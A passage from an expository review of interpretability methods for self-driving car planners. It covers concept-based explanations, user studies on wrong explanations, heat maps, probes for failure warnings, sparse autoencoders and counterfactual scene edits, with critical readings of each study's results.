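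A concept's name can also mislead if the scoring layer uses the concept for something else. The classifier's estimates are continuous numbers, and small differences between them can give the scoring layer information unrelated to the name, which is known as concept leakage. For example, the original planner might have slowed down in the rain, even though none of the concepts refers to rain. With no cyclist nearby, the estimate for "close to cyclist" might happen to be 0.20 on dry roads and 0.25 on wet ones. Because training rewards the scoring layer for copying the original planner, the layer may learn to slow the car at 0.25. The car would then slow because of the rain, using a number named after cyclists.

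The reported figures give some reason to suspect leakage in CW-Net. It drives about as well as leading planners, even though every score passes through concepts whose detections were mostly false alarms in the preprint's tests. It could also drive this well without leakage, since a false alarm about a cyclist who is slightly too far away to count as close may do no harm, and ordinary driving may seldom depend on the rarer concepts. Rounding every concept estimate to 0 or 1 before it reaches the scoring layer would help test for leakage. Some loss of performance would be expected, because rounding also discards the classifier's uncertainty, but a collapse would suggest that the planner had been relying on information that the concept names do not convey.

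Even an accurate concept with a high value may not be the reason for a decision. Suppose the scoring layer multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results. "Approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.9 with a weight of 1 contributes 0.9, while "close to cyclist" at 0.3 with a weight of 5 contributes 1.5. A display of the values alone would draw attention to the stopped vehicle, although the cyclist had more influence on the score, so an auditor also needs to see the contributions.

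The guarantee also covers only the planner. In Tomov's own cyclist case, the backup system, a separate program, braked the car. This contradicts his claim that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". A driver who took that claim literally would look for the cause among the concepts instead of in the backup system.

### How people react to wrong explanations

A display like this will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how wrong explanations affect the people who receive them. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched nine driving scenarios in three versions. The car drove correctly in all three, and only the explanation differed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation was that it was braking because a pedestrian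 was crossing. The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist. The third gave the wrong action and the wrong reason, that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
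| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The fall in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, because the driving never changed. The reaction is not unreasonable, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may have a faulty detector, and viewers cannot know that the researchers scripted the error. Wrong descriptions of the action lowered confidence further if acting on them would have caused an accident. The participants were young (average age 23.6), and seeing three versions of the same scene may have made the errors more noticeable.

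These participants could catch the mistakes by looking at the road, but looking at the road doesn't show a passenger whether a planner's score depended on a stopped vehicle. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research, outside driving, in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Passengers may likewise miss errors in explanations of a planner's internal workings, and the danger would then be that they wrongly believe the system, rather than that they lose confidence in it.

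In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator for three drives of about four minutes each. On one drive, the spoken explanations used general terms that hid any mistakes in the car's perception, such as "vehicle" for a bicycle or "traffic sign" for a red light. The other two drives used specific explanations, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. The errors never affected the driving.

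Average anxiety, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 2.81 with vague explanations, 2.79 with one specific error and 3.93 with twelve. People felt about as safe with vague explanations (4.89) as with one specific error (4.93), but less safe with twelve (3.86). According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made people feel less safe, but the difference of 0.04 was not significant. The vague drive had no defined rate of perception errors, so the study cannot show how people would react to the same faults with and without disclosure.

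A passenger's comfort is a poor measure of how well an explanation works. If a car misidentifies half of what it describes, an anxious passenger understands it better than a calm one. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that information about such errors would be useful to remote operators and developers even if passengers would rather not have it. People also may not prefer the explanations that make them safest. In an earlier simulator study that Kaufman and colleagues describe, drivers were safest when the car explained both how it was acting and why, but they preferred to hear only why.

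### Showing drivers what the car has missed

A driver who supervises a car needs an explanation most when the car fails without warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied such failures with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver met six hazards that the car did not handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and no alarm sounded. The researchers projected information onto the view of the road. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path for the next three to five seconds, some saw both, and some saw neither. Drivers who saw this information could recognize a failure if a hazard had no box or the planned path ran through it.

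The boxes raised drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path increased their trust most, though more trust is hard to count as a benefit when the car is about to hit someone. The statistical analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness. However, the drivers rated their own awareness, and each of the eight combinations of display and lighting had about six drivers.

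The result fits what happened on Motional's track, where the driver took more care because there was no sign that the car had recognized the cyclist. But Wang and colleagues produced the failures by hand, so drivers could take a missing box to mean that the car had missed the hazard. A classifier like the one in the CW-Net preprint would also leave out nearly a quarter of the concepts that were present, and its false alarms would outnumber its correct reports by more than three to one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether drivers would keep paying attention to a display with that many errors.

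### From a driver's prediction to an engineer's diagnosis

At least three faults could produce a low value for "close to cyclist" when a cyclist is in plain view. The perception system may have missed the cyclist, the planner may not have received the detection, or the concept classifier may have failed. The driver should be more careful in every case and doesn't need to know which fault occurred, but an engineer does because each needs a different repair. Retraining the detector would not have helped on Motional's car, where the detector worked but the planner lacked the input.

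A driver can predict the car's behaviour well from a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the car stops at a spot where there happens to be a cone, but something else causes the stop. Someone who believes cones make the car stop will still predict the stop correctly as long as the cone stays there. The prediction fails only when the cone is removed and the car still stops, or when the car drives past a cone somewhere else. Scoring people on their predictions therefore does not show whether they understand the fault, unless the test includes situations in which the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

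MIT News presents the experiments as evidence that CW-Net can help engineers troubleshoot. In the road cases, the display did give clues about where to look next, and with the phantom vehicle it gave a reason to doubt the driver's first guess. The results from the nine Motional experts in the online study are weaker evidence, because the reported improvement was in predicting the car's behaviour, which is a different task from locating a fault. Researchers could test troubleshooting directly by planting known faults in a planner, such as a disconnected input or a mislabelled concept, and giving the display to half of a group of engineers. They could then compare how many faults each half found, how long they took, and how often they repaired the wrong part.

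## What can be read inside a policy that was not built for inspection?

Kenny and colleagues made Motional's planner readable by replacing its last layer. An auditor who has to explain a crash usually needs to study a network that nobody modified in this way, exactly as it was when the car was driving. Post hoc methods make this possible. Some find the parts of the camera image that affected the plan, while others examine the network's internal activity.

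### Heat maps over the camera picture

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to its effect on the policy's output. Integrated Gradients, a standard way to calculate one, gradually changes a baseline picture into the real one and adds up how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the output at each step. *TuringPAI* (2026) uses it to compare two versions of a driving model during left turns. In one scene, the newer version's map highlights the area around a vulnerable road user at the front left more clearly than the older version's map does. The paper presents this only as a qualitative difference that may indicate an additional cue.

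A more direct method is to hide parts of the picture and run the policy again. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divide the pictures from six cameras into small patches and search for a set of patches S with a high value of

F(S) = −a × (shift in the plan when only S is visible) + b × (shift in the plan when S is hidden)

Here a and b are weights, and the shift is the distance between the new path and the original one. A set of patches scores well if the policy can reproduce its plan from those patches alone but not without them. Suppose the plan moves by 0.2 metres when only the parked van and the lane beside it are visible, and by 3 metres when they are hidden. With both weights at 1, F is 2.8. There are too many combinations of patches to try them all, so the search repeatedly adds the group of neighbouring patches that raises F most, then ranks the patches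 within each group.

The highlighted patches in such a map affect the plan, but the map doesn't show what the network inferred from them. If the car in the van example had hit the cyclist, a bright patch over the cyclist would be equally consistent with a policy that misestimated the cyclist's speed and one that misclassified the cyclist as a parked motorcycle. Those errors would need different repairs. Hiding patches also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, so the policy may be reacting partly to the blank areas.

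Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a network may respond to lighting, weather or the car's own speed, which a heat map cannot show because they have no specific location in the image. In one planner they studied, the image network's design also tended to produce a strong signal in the centre of the map, which could hide the meaningful signal.

Heat maps may be more useful as warnings than as explanations. Yang and colleagues reduced each map to three numbers measuring how concentrated it was overall, how far it spread within each camera's view, and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. A simple statistical model used these numbers to predict whether a planned path would hit a recorded obstacle. Its ROC-AUC was about 0.77 for each of three planners, including UniAD, so it gave a randomly chosen colliding plan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen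 safe one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model using only the number and arrangement of objects in the scene scored between 0.55 and 0.64, so the maps reflected more than busy traffic. But the three numbers don't depend on what the bright patches contain, so a cyclist and a shadow of the same size in the same place would produce the same values.

### Probes and early warnings

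*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, distinguishes these methods from those that identify which inputs matter. Probes are among the simplest ways to look inside a network. Researchers record the network's activity in many situations, label each recording with a fact about the situation, and train a small model, the probe, to predict the fact from the activity. If the probe succeeds in new situations, the activity must contain information about that fact.

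Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, use a probe to warn that a policy is about to fail. The policies they study keep separate arrays of numbers, called tokens, for surrounding objects, the car itself (the "ego" vehicle) and the road. SRP (Structured Representation Probe) multiplies the numbers in each token by learned weights and adds them up to give a risk score ℓ. It has one set of weights for objects, one for the car and one for the road. It then combines the scores with the formula

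pooled score = τ × log[(1/N) × Σ exp(ℓ/τ)]

where N is the number of tokens and τ, normally 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If four tokens score 3, −1, −1 and −1, their average is 0, and the one sign of danger disappears. The formula instead averages their exponentials (20.09, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.37), which gives 5.30, and takes the logarithm, which gives about 1.67. A final step converts this to a warning score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.

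Dividing by N stops the score from rising merely because the scene contains more objects. If each of the four tokens appeared twice, the pooled score would still be 1.67. But in crowded scenes, the division can also dilute a single high score. One token scoring 3 and 23 scoring −1 would pool to only 0.17.

Liang and colleagues tested SRP on three policies that drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes. They used 132 routes to train the probes, 44 for validation and 44 for the final test. A failure was a collision, a red-light or stop-sign offence, or a departure from the route, and the probe's task was to identify moments up to two seconds before one. They chose the alarm thresholds on the validation routes and then kept them fixed. The main comparison method, temporal consistency, measures how much the car's plans and controls have changed over recent moments. In the table below, event recall is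 the share of first failures on a route that had a warning in the preceding two seconds.

| Policy | Monitor | ROC-AUC | Event recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.833 | 0.437 | 5.20% |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.601 | 4.30% |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.868 | 0.765 | 5.65% |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.557 | 4.79% |
| VAD | SRP | 0.853 | 0.812 | 5.77% |
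| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.698 | 4.35% |

On DriveTransformer, SRP had the better ROC-AUC but warned of fewer failures and raised more false alarms. This is possible because ROC-AUC counts moments, whereas event recall counts failures. SRP flagged 26% of the moments just before a failure and temporal consistency only 13%, but SRP's alarms were apparently bunched before fewer failures. The paper's main comparison hides most of this difference, because it sets each threshold using the test routes themselves. Event recall on DriveTransformer is then almost equal, at 0.497 for SRP and 0.505 for temporal consistency. The fixed thresholds are closer to real use, where an operator has to choose the alarm level in advance. (A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about three seconds of alarm in every minute of uneventful driving.)

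It is also unclear whether the policy's internal activity contains more warning signs than its visible plans do. SRP had an advantage over temporal consistency in the table because it had learned from labelled failures. When Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on the signals behind temporal consistency, its ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer rose to 0.791. SRP reached 0.793 when they trained it without additional failure-type labels. Those labels therefore account for most of SRP's remaining lead, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the value of the internal information.

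SRP reveals little about the cause of a failure. A version that read only the car's own tokens had an event recall of 0.495, almost the same as the full probe. A version without the object tokens did slightly better, at 0.506. The probe evidently did not need to identify the hazard. It may have learned to recognise manoeuvres that often go wrong, such as a fast turn. Liang and colleagues warn against interpreting the scores for objects, car and road as causes. A successful probe also does not show that the policy uses the information. In these tests, the policies still failed even when their activity contained information that predicted the failure.

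### Did the policy see the other vehicle coming?

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether a policy predicts where nearby vehicles will go, which is closer to what an auditor would ask. They studied an imitation policy trained on between 100 and 80,000 recorded scenes, and another trained on up to 10,000 scenes by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. Both received the positions and speeds of objects, not camera images. They also probed SMART, an existing model that predicts the movements of several vehicles at once.

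The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid of squares, each 12.5 metres wide. They trained probes to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. Because the vehicle's current position and speed might be enough to make this prediction, they also trained the same kind of probe on the policy's raw input as a baseline. Only an improvement over this baseline suggests that the network has made the prediction easier to read.

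For the imitation policy, the improvement in F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) at one second rose from 0.02 with 100 training scenes to 0.07 with 10,000, and then levelled off. The policy's rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 18% to 7% before levelling off too. Even so, the probes for other vehicles never reached an F1 of 0.10, while probes for the car's own future position exceeded 0.50. This suggests that the policy represented its own plan much more clearly than the movements of the vehicles around it, although the network may store information about those movements in a form too complex for these simple probes to read.

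The predictions came late before collisions. Jeon and colleagues compared the probe's signal in the seconds before a crash with its average over whole drives. For the imitation policy, the signal stayed weak and scattered until the last second, when it concentrated near the car. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that much of the grid had too few cases to analyse. The analysis covers only encounters that ended in a crash. Comparing them with similar encounters that ended safely would show whether late prediction distinguishes the crashes or is normal for these policies.

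A separate test suggests that the policies relied inappropriately on other vehicles. When Jeon and colleagues removed every other vehicle from the simulation, both policies left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. The researchers link this to the training data, in which the car rarely drives alone. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more scenes.

The researchers tested whether the policies use their predictions by changing those predictions. A trained probe has a set of weights for each square, which show which internal numbers to raise to make the probe predict that square. The researchers added a multiple of one square's weights to the network's early activity for one vehicle, as if the network had predicted that the vehicle would go to that square. They then read the car's plan with another probe further along in the network.

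In one set of cases, the researchers moved a vehicle's predicted position so that it conflicted with the car's plan. The plan adapted in 28 of 43 cases for the imitation policy, 32 of 53 for the reinforcement learning policy and 33 of 51 for SMART. In another set, they corrected a wrong prediction by the network. The plan became safer or closer to the correct path in 8 of 16 cases for the imitation policy, 5 of 5 for the reinforcement learning policy and 7 of 13 for SMART.

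These results are evidence that the policies use their predictions of other vehicles, which the probes alone could not establish. But the researchers judged success by the plan the second probe read, and did not let the car drive with the corrected prediction. They also tried only 34 corrections, and 14 failed. As a check, they inserted random predictions in some examples. The plan stayed the same in one and began to zigzag in another. They do not report how often random predictions improved a plan, which would show how much of the success came from the correction itself.

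### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list of concepts

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead produces candidate concepts, which people then try to name. It is needed because a single number inside a network often helps to represent several unrelated things. Suppose a network represents "car ahead" by the pair of numbers (1, 1) and "wet road" by (1, −1). Activity of (2, 2) then means a car ahead, and (2, −2) means a wet road. The first number is 2 in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at that number could not tell them apart.

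The autoencoder looks for such patterns, or directions, by trying to rebuild each recorded activity x from a small selection of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d are the same for every scene, while the amounts z vary between scenes and are mostly zero. Training adjusts the directions to minimise the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version. Each direction and its amount form one unit of the autoencoder, and researchers hope that each unit stands for a single concept.

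Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to GTRS, a camera-based planner that scores a large set of candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output, called a head, for each part of the NAVSIM score, such as progress or staying on the drivable road. They placed the autoencoder just before these heads, so each candidate path had its own list of active units. The version they chose had 256 units, and up to 64 could be active at once, so a single score can depend on dozens of concepts.

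To name a unit, they looked at the scenes in which it was most active, grouped it with units that tended to be active at the same time, and traced its influence back to the camera image. Several units responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene, this unit was highly active but counted against the straight path that GTRS chose. Its activity showed that a left turn was possible, and its negative contribution reflected the choice not to take it.

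The researchers also removed inputs one at a time to see which units changed. In iPad, a second planner they studied, removing the rear camera changed no units. This suggests that the planner ignores everything behind the car, which is useful for an audit even if nobody can say what any unit represents.

### Tying concepts to scores

An active unit may have no effect on the decision. A circuit is the set of parts responsible for a behaviour. According to the 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, the usual test for including an internal activity in a circuit is whether changing that activity changes the network's prediction.

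For GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard first used a quick approximation to estimate every unit's effect on every head. They then tested the most promising units exactly, by replacing each unit's value with its average and measuring how far the head's output moved:

effect of unit i on head h = average of |output of h − output of h with unit i at its average|

If a head's output moves from 0.90 to 0.84 in one scene and from 0.80 to 0.82 in another, the effect is 0.04. The circuit includes only units whose effect is large compared with the strongest effect on the same head. A link therefore shows that a unit is among the most influential for that head, but not that its influence is large in absolute terms.

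The "car ahead" units affected all the heads. For paths likely to hit the car in front, they influenced the two collision heads much more strongly, as they should. But one of these units, unit 58, also influenced the head that predicts whether a path will comply with traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which a car close in front often means that traffic is queuing at a junction. If so, the unit is a shortcut, much like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example. A planner that relied heavily on it might fail to stop at a red light when there was no car ahead.

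The intervention shows that unit 58 affects the traffic-light score, assuming the autoencoder represents the network accurately. It is still an inference that the unit does so because of queues at junctions, and nobody has shown that GTRS runs red lights for this reason. The paths GTRS chose scored 0.9987 for traffic-light compliance, so the tests contained very few red-light failures to explain.

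The design of the heads makes this kind of analysis harder. A path gets the highest traffic-light score if it breaks no rule, so a scene with no traffic light scores as well as one where the car stops correctly at red. An auditor who looks at the highest scores will learn little about how the network recognises a red light. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend training heads to score violations instead, so that a high output would point to evidence of a problem.

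### Suppressing harmful units

If a unit makes the driving worse, engineers can hold it at zero without retraining the policy. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with three units. They chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and units 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. The table shows the NAVSIM results on a scale from 0 to 1.

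| Measure | Autoencoder unchanged | Three units at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The original planner scored 0.524 without an autoencoder, and inserting one lowered its score. The improvement should therefore be measured against the original planner, which makes it 0.069 rather than the 0.096 in the table.

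Suppression changed the planner's behaviour, but it may not have removed a mistaken concept. The planner became more cautious and lost a tenth of a point of progress. A car that covers less ground in four seconds has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something, and NAVSIM penalises both heavily. A simple preference for slower paths might have given the original planner some of the same gain. Motzkus and Bernhard also selected the three units for their effects on the scores, not for any property that people could name, so an engineer would know that unit 177 was harmful but not what the planner had been getting wrong.

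The score can also change when no units are suppressed. With a different, 1,024-unit autoencoder, the planner scored 0.552, higher than the original. A 128-unit version lowered the score to 0.418, even though it reproduced 98% of the variation in the network's activity. Small reproduction errors evidently have a large effect on this planner's score. The paper does not report a test of suppressing random sets of three units, which would show how unusual a gain of 0.069 is.

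### Does a unit's name predict what it does?

People usually name a unit after the scenes in which it is active. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a name also predicts the unit's effect on the plan. They trained sparse autoencoders on a single-camera planner that proposes 50 paths and scores them. They then used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded which units' activations changed. Separately, they increased the activation of each of these units in the original scenes and measured whether the planner braked harder.

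If a unit becomes more active at a red light and helps cause the car to stop, turning it up should increase braking. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a unit's response to the edits and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. An auditor who labelled a unit "red light" from the pictures would often be wrong to assume that it helps to stop the car. Gagvani and colleagues note that imperfect edits may have weakened the relationship, and they tested the planner only in open loop.

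Groups of units identified whether the car was going straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without direction labels. This accuracy is less informative than it looks because the planner receives the intended direction as an input and feeds it into the part of the network that the autoencoder analyses. That input and the car's past motion, separately and in combination, accounted for 67% of the variation in the units. The camera picture played a part in only the remaining third.

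Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, studied larger networks that predict how a scene will develop as well as what the car should do. Their method represents each concept by a group of up to four directions, because a concept such as a car has several aspects that vary together. They compared the units with labels for cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights in real pictures. Even the best-matching units had an average F1 of only about 0.35. More accurate reconstruction of the networks' activity did not guarantee more meaningful units, since one type of autoencoder was less accurate than the standard type but agreed better with the labels.

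The researchers also prevented collisions in two simulated scenes. In one, they strengthened part of a concept associated with cars, and the car slowed down behind a truck that it would otherwise have hit. In the other, they removed a concept associated with the road, and the car slowed and changed its path. Both changes worked with three different random starting points. However, the researchers had found the changes by searching on these same two scenes, and the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the network's total original activity at that point. Changes this large could put the network into a state that never occurs in normal driving. They show that the activity can control the car, but they are weak evidence that the original crash happened because the network's "car" concept was too faint.

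### What is missing from the list

None of these interventions can show that a list of concepts is complete. Motzkus and Bernhard accept that it is generally not feasible to give every unit a clear meaning. The list also depends on the researchers' choices, such as the number of units. With too few, separate concepts merge, while with too many, information such as the car's speed spreads across several units and some units may memorise particular drives.

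The GTRS results suggest that what an autoencoder leaves out can matter. The version with 256 units reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the network's activity, yet inserting it lowered the planner's score, so the missing 0.5% must have included something the planner used.

An autoencoder is most likely to miss the rarest hazards, which is a serious problem for an audit. It learns from recorded scenes and gains little by reserving a unit for something that appears in only a few of them. If no unit responds to a mattress lying in the road, the policy may not respond to mattresses, or the autoencoder may have missed a response that exists. To find out which, an auditor would have to put a mattress in front of the car, in simulation or in an edited image, and see whether the policy's plan changes.

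## Does editing the scene show what a policy responds to?

Removing an object from a camera image and rerunning the policy works like a controlled experiment, as long as nothing else in the image changes. If the plan changes, that is evidence that the object affected it. An unchanged plan is harder to interpret, because something else in the scene may be enough to produce the same plan. For example, a car waiting at a red light should plan to wait whether or not someone is on the crossing.

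Removing an object from an image is harder than deleting it from PlanT 2.0's object list, because software has to fill in the road and buildings that the object was hiding. Flaws in the filled-in area may also affect the plan.

### Searching for the smallest change

Early counterfactual explanations mostly ran the test in reverse. Researchers chose a different decision and searched for the smallest change to the picture that would produce it. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, did this for a network that decides whether a car can move forward or must stop or slow down. Their search minimises

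decision loss + λ × distance from the original picture

The decision loss is low when the network makes the other decision, and λ sets the penalty for changing the picture. The result might be the same street with a green light instead of a red one, which would show that the light's colour affected the decision.

An unrestricted search for counterfactual explanations tends to find less useful changes, such as ones too faint for people to notice that still flip a network's decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that such adversarial examples are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations, and argue that the difference lies in what the change means. STEEX therefore considers only pictures that an image generator can produce with the original layout, so it can repaint a traffic light but not move it. *OCTET* (Zemni and colleagues, 2023) can also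 move objects. Slides from Valeo (2025), the car-parts supplier behind STEEX, report a study with two groups of 20 people. Those who saw counterfactual explanations correctly predicted the model's decisions 70% of the time, against 52% for the others, and 65% of them detected a bias that nobody in the other group noticed.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes removing objects from a scene to find the one whose absence changes a policy's decision from "Stop" to "Go". Recent studies do the same for policies that plan a path, and measure how far the path moves.

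### The Check-Up

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang and colleagues apply a procedure they call the Check-Up to six released policies: the planners LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, and the vision-language-action models SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5. Each test starts from a real frame with a pedestrian near the car's path. One edit paints the pedestrian out, and another darkens the image and tints it blue to imitate night. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses laser data, so the researchers deleted the laser points inside the pedestrian's bounding box.

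An independent object detector was used to check the edits. It detected a pedestrian in every original picture, in 8.5% of the pictures with the pedestrian removed, and in 89.9% of the night-style pictures.

The researchers then calculated two displacements:

- F is the average distance between the plans made with and without the pedestrian.
- I is the average distance between the plans made from the original and the night-style picture.

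Both compare the car's planned positions every tenth of a second over 2.5 seconds. If F is 0.1 metres and I is 0.4, the pedestrian moved the plan a quarter as far as the lighting did.

A plan can also move towards the pedestrian, so a large F is not enough to count as avoidance. Yang and colleagues required both F and the increase in average clearance from the pedestrian to be at least 0.5 metres. Where they had a night-style plan for comparison, F also had to exceed I.

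The researchers first applied these criteria to six policies on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, and 35 of the 1,476 cases counted as avoidance. This count is not very informative, because the car was standing still in most of the recordings and its plan did not need to change. They therefore reran every scene with the speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. From the runs at the recorded speed and these two speeds, they selected the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went.

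Of the 787 such cases, 15 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. The median change in clearance was 3 centimetres or less for every policy. Nothing else in the scene was keeping the plan away from the pedestrian, so a second cause cannot explain the unchanged plans.

### Five exams

The Check-Up also grades each policy on five exams, using frames from nuScenes:

- Exposure is the length of the planned path divided by the length of the path the human drove.
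- Hazard sensitivity is the safety gained by having the pedestrian in the picture, on a scale from −1 to 1. It averages the changes in four measures: whether the plan avoids a collision, how close it comes, how soon it comes within a metre, and its average clearance. It covers only cases that need a reaction.
- Scaling is the rank correlation between that gain and the braking the scene demands. A car at 8 metres per second, 10 metres from a pedestrian, has to brake at 4 metres per second squared to stop 2 metres short.
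- Specificity measures whether the plan stays put when the pedestrian requires no reaction.
- Lighting is the average F divided by the average I.

Specificity is exp(−shift / 0.5), with the shift in metres. A needless shift of 0.14 metres scores about 0.76, and one of 0.5 metres scores 0.37. A policy that ignored pedestrians would score a perfect 1, so the specificity score means little without a measure of hazard sensitivity.

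| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
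| Pass mark | 0.8 to 1.2 | at least 0.15 | above 0 | at least 0.8 | above 1 |

Every policy failed on hazard sensitivity and lighting. The human drivers' recorded paths scored 0.57 for hazard sensitivity, but those paths also differ from the policies' plans for reasons other than the pedestrian.

The exams help explain the collision rates. At 8 metres per second, DiffusionDrive's plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 9.2% when the pedestrian was removed. SimLingo's rates were 40.5% and 36.6%. The large difference between the policies comes mainly from how far they plan to drive, and seeing the pedestrian changes little. DiffusionDrive mostly plans short paths, so someone who looked only at collisions might mistake it for a careful policy. If engineers later retrained it to drive at a normal pace, it could hit pedestrians more often.

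A low lighting score is not necessarily a fault. The night-style edit changes the whole picture, while removing a pedestrian changes only a small part of it, and a careful driver may well slow down in the dark, as Nguyen and colleagues made their expert do. It is more worrying that three policies planned to drive faster under the night-style edit: DiffusionDrive by 37%, SimLingo by 16% and LTF by 12%. Their plans also passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2 slowed by 8%. It was the only policy with laser data, but one policy is not enough to show that the laser data made the difference.

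### From Boston to Singapore

An auditor would like to test a policy in one place and know how it will behave in another. Yang and colleagues examined 88 frames from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and wrote down seven predictions before calculating any results for Singapore, where it keeps left. They tested these on 148 Singapore frames. Alpamayo-1.5 replaced an earlier model after they wrote the predictions, so the test covers only the other five policies.

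Four predictions held. The lighting edit still moved every policy's plan further than the pedestrian did. The policies ranked in nearly the same order on exposure (a rank correlation of 0.90). The rank correlation for specificity just reached the required 0.60, but this is weak evidence, since five policies in random order would reach 0.60 about one time in six. SimLingo again had the most collisions, and it collided almost as often with the pedestrian visible as with the pedestrian removed.

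The exact scores did not transfer, since only 60% stayed within the range estimated in Boston and the prediction required more than 70%. The prediction that hazard sensitivity would stay clearly below 0.15 also failed, because the margins of error for DiffusionDrive (estimated at 0.09) and DiffusionDriveV2 (0.11) extended to 0.18 and 0.20. The remaining failed prediction linked the directions of the two kinds of plan change to how much a policy would shift between cities, but the data suggested the opposite relationship.

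Fourteen frames were enough to establish the lighting result for every policy. The hazard sensitivity test, which matters most for safety, can take hundreds of frames because few contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction.

The edits may not be necessary for ranking policies. Specificity in Boston predicted which policies would keep clear of pedestrians in the Singapore NAVSIM scenes, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A plain count of planned collisions with pedestrians on the nuScenes frames did almost as well, at 0.81. The edits are more useful for explaining why one policy ranks above another.

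### Where the Check-Up could mislead

The tests are open-loop, whereas a real car replans several times a second, so a policy that ignores a pedestrian in one plan might brake in the next. The result shows that these policies seldom planned to avoid the pedestrian at the moment tested, but it doesn't show that they would have hit 98% of the pedestrians.

The altered speeds also create situations that never happened. AutoVLA receives four successive frames from each camera, so its speed input might be 8 metres per second while the frames show that the car is stationary. Some of the pedestrians may have walked in front of the car only because it had stopped. At the recorded speeds, however, 1 case in 53 showed avoidance, about the same rate as at the altered speeds.

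Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, including the half-metre for avoidance and the pass marks in the exams. A lower threshold would have counted more cases, but the median change was 3 centimetres or less, so it would have made little difference to the typical case.

Imperfect edits could make F too large or too small. F will be too large if the policy reacts to smudges left by the painting. To estimate this effect, the researchers pasted painted patches onto empty road, which moved the plans 5% to 17% as far as removing a pedestrian did. F may be too small if the edit leaves the pedestrian's shadow behind, because the policy may still respond to it. A detector trained to find people may not detect the shadow.

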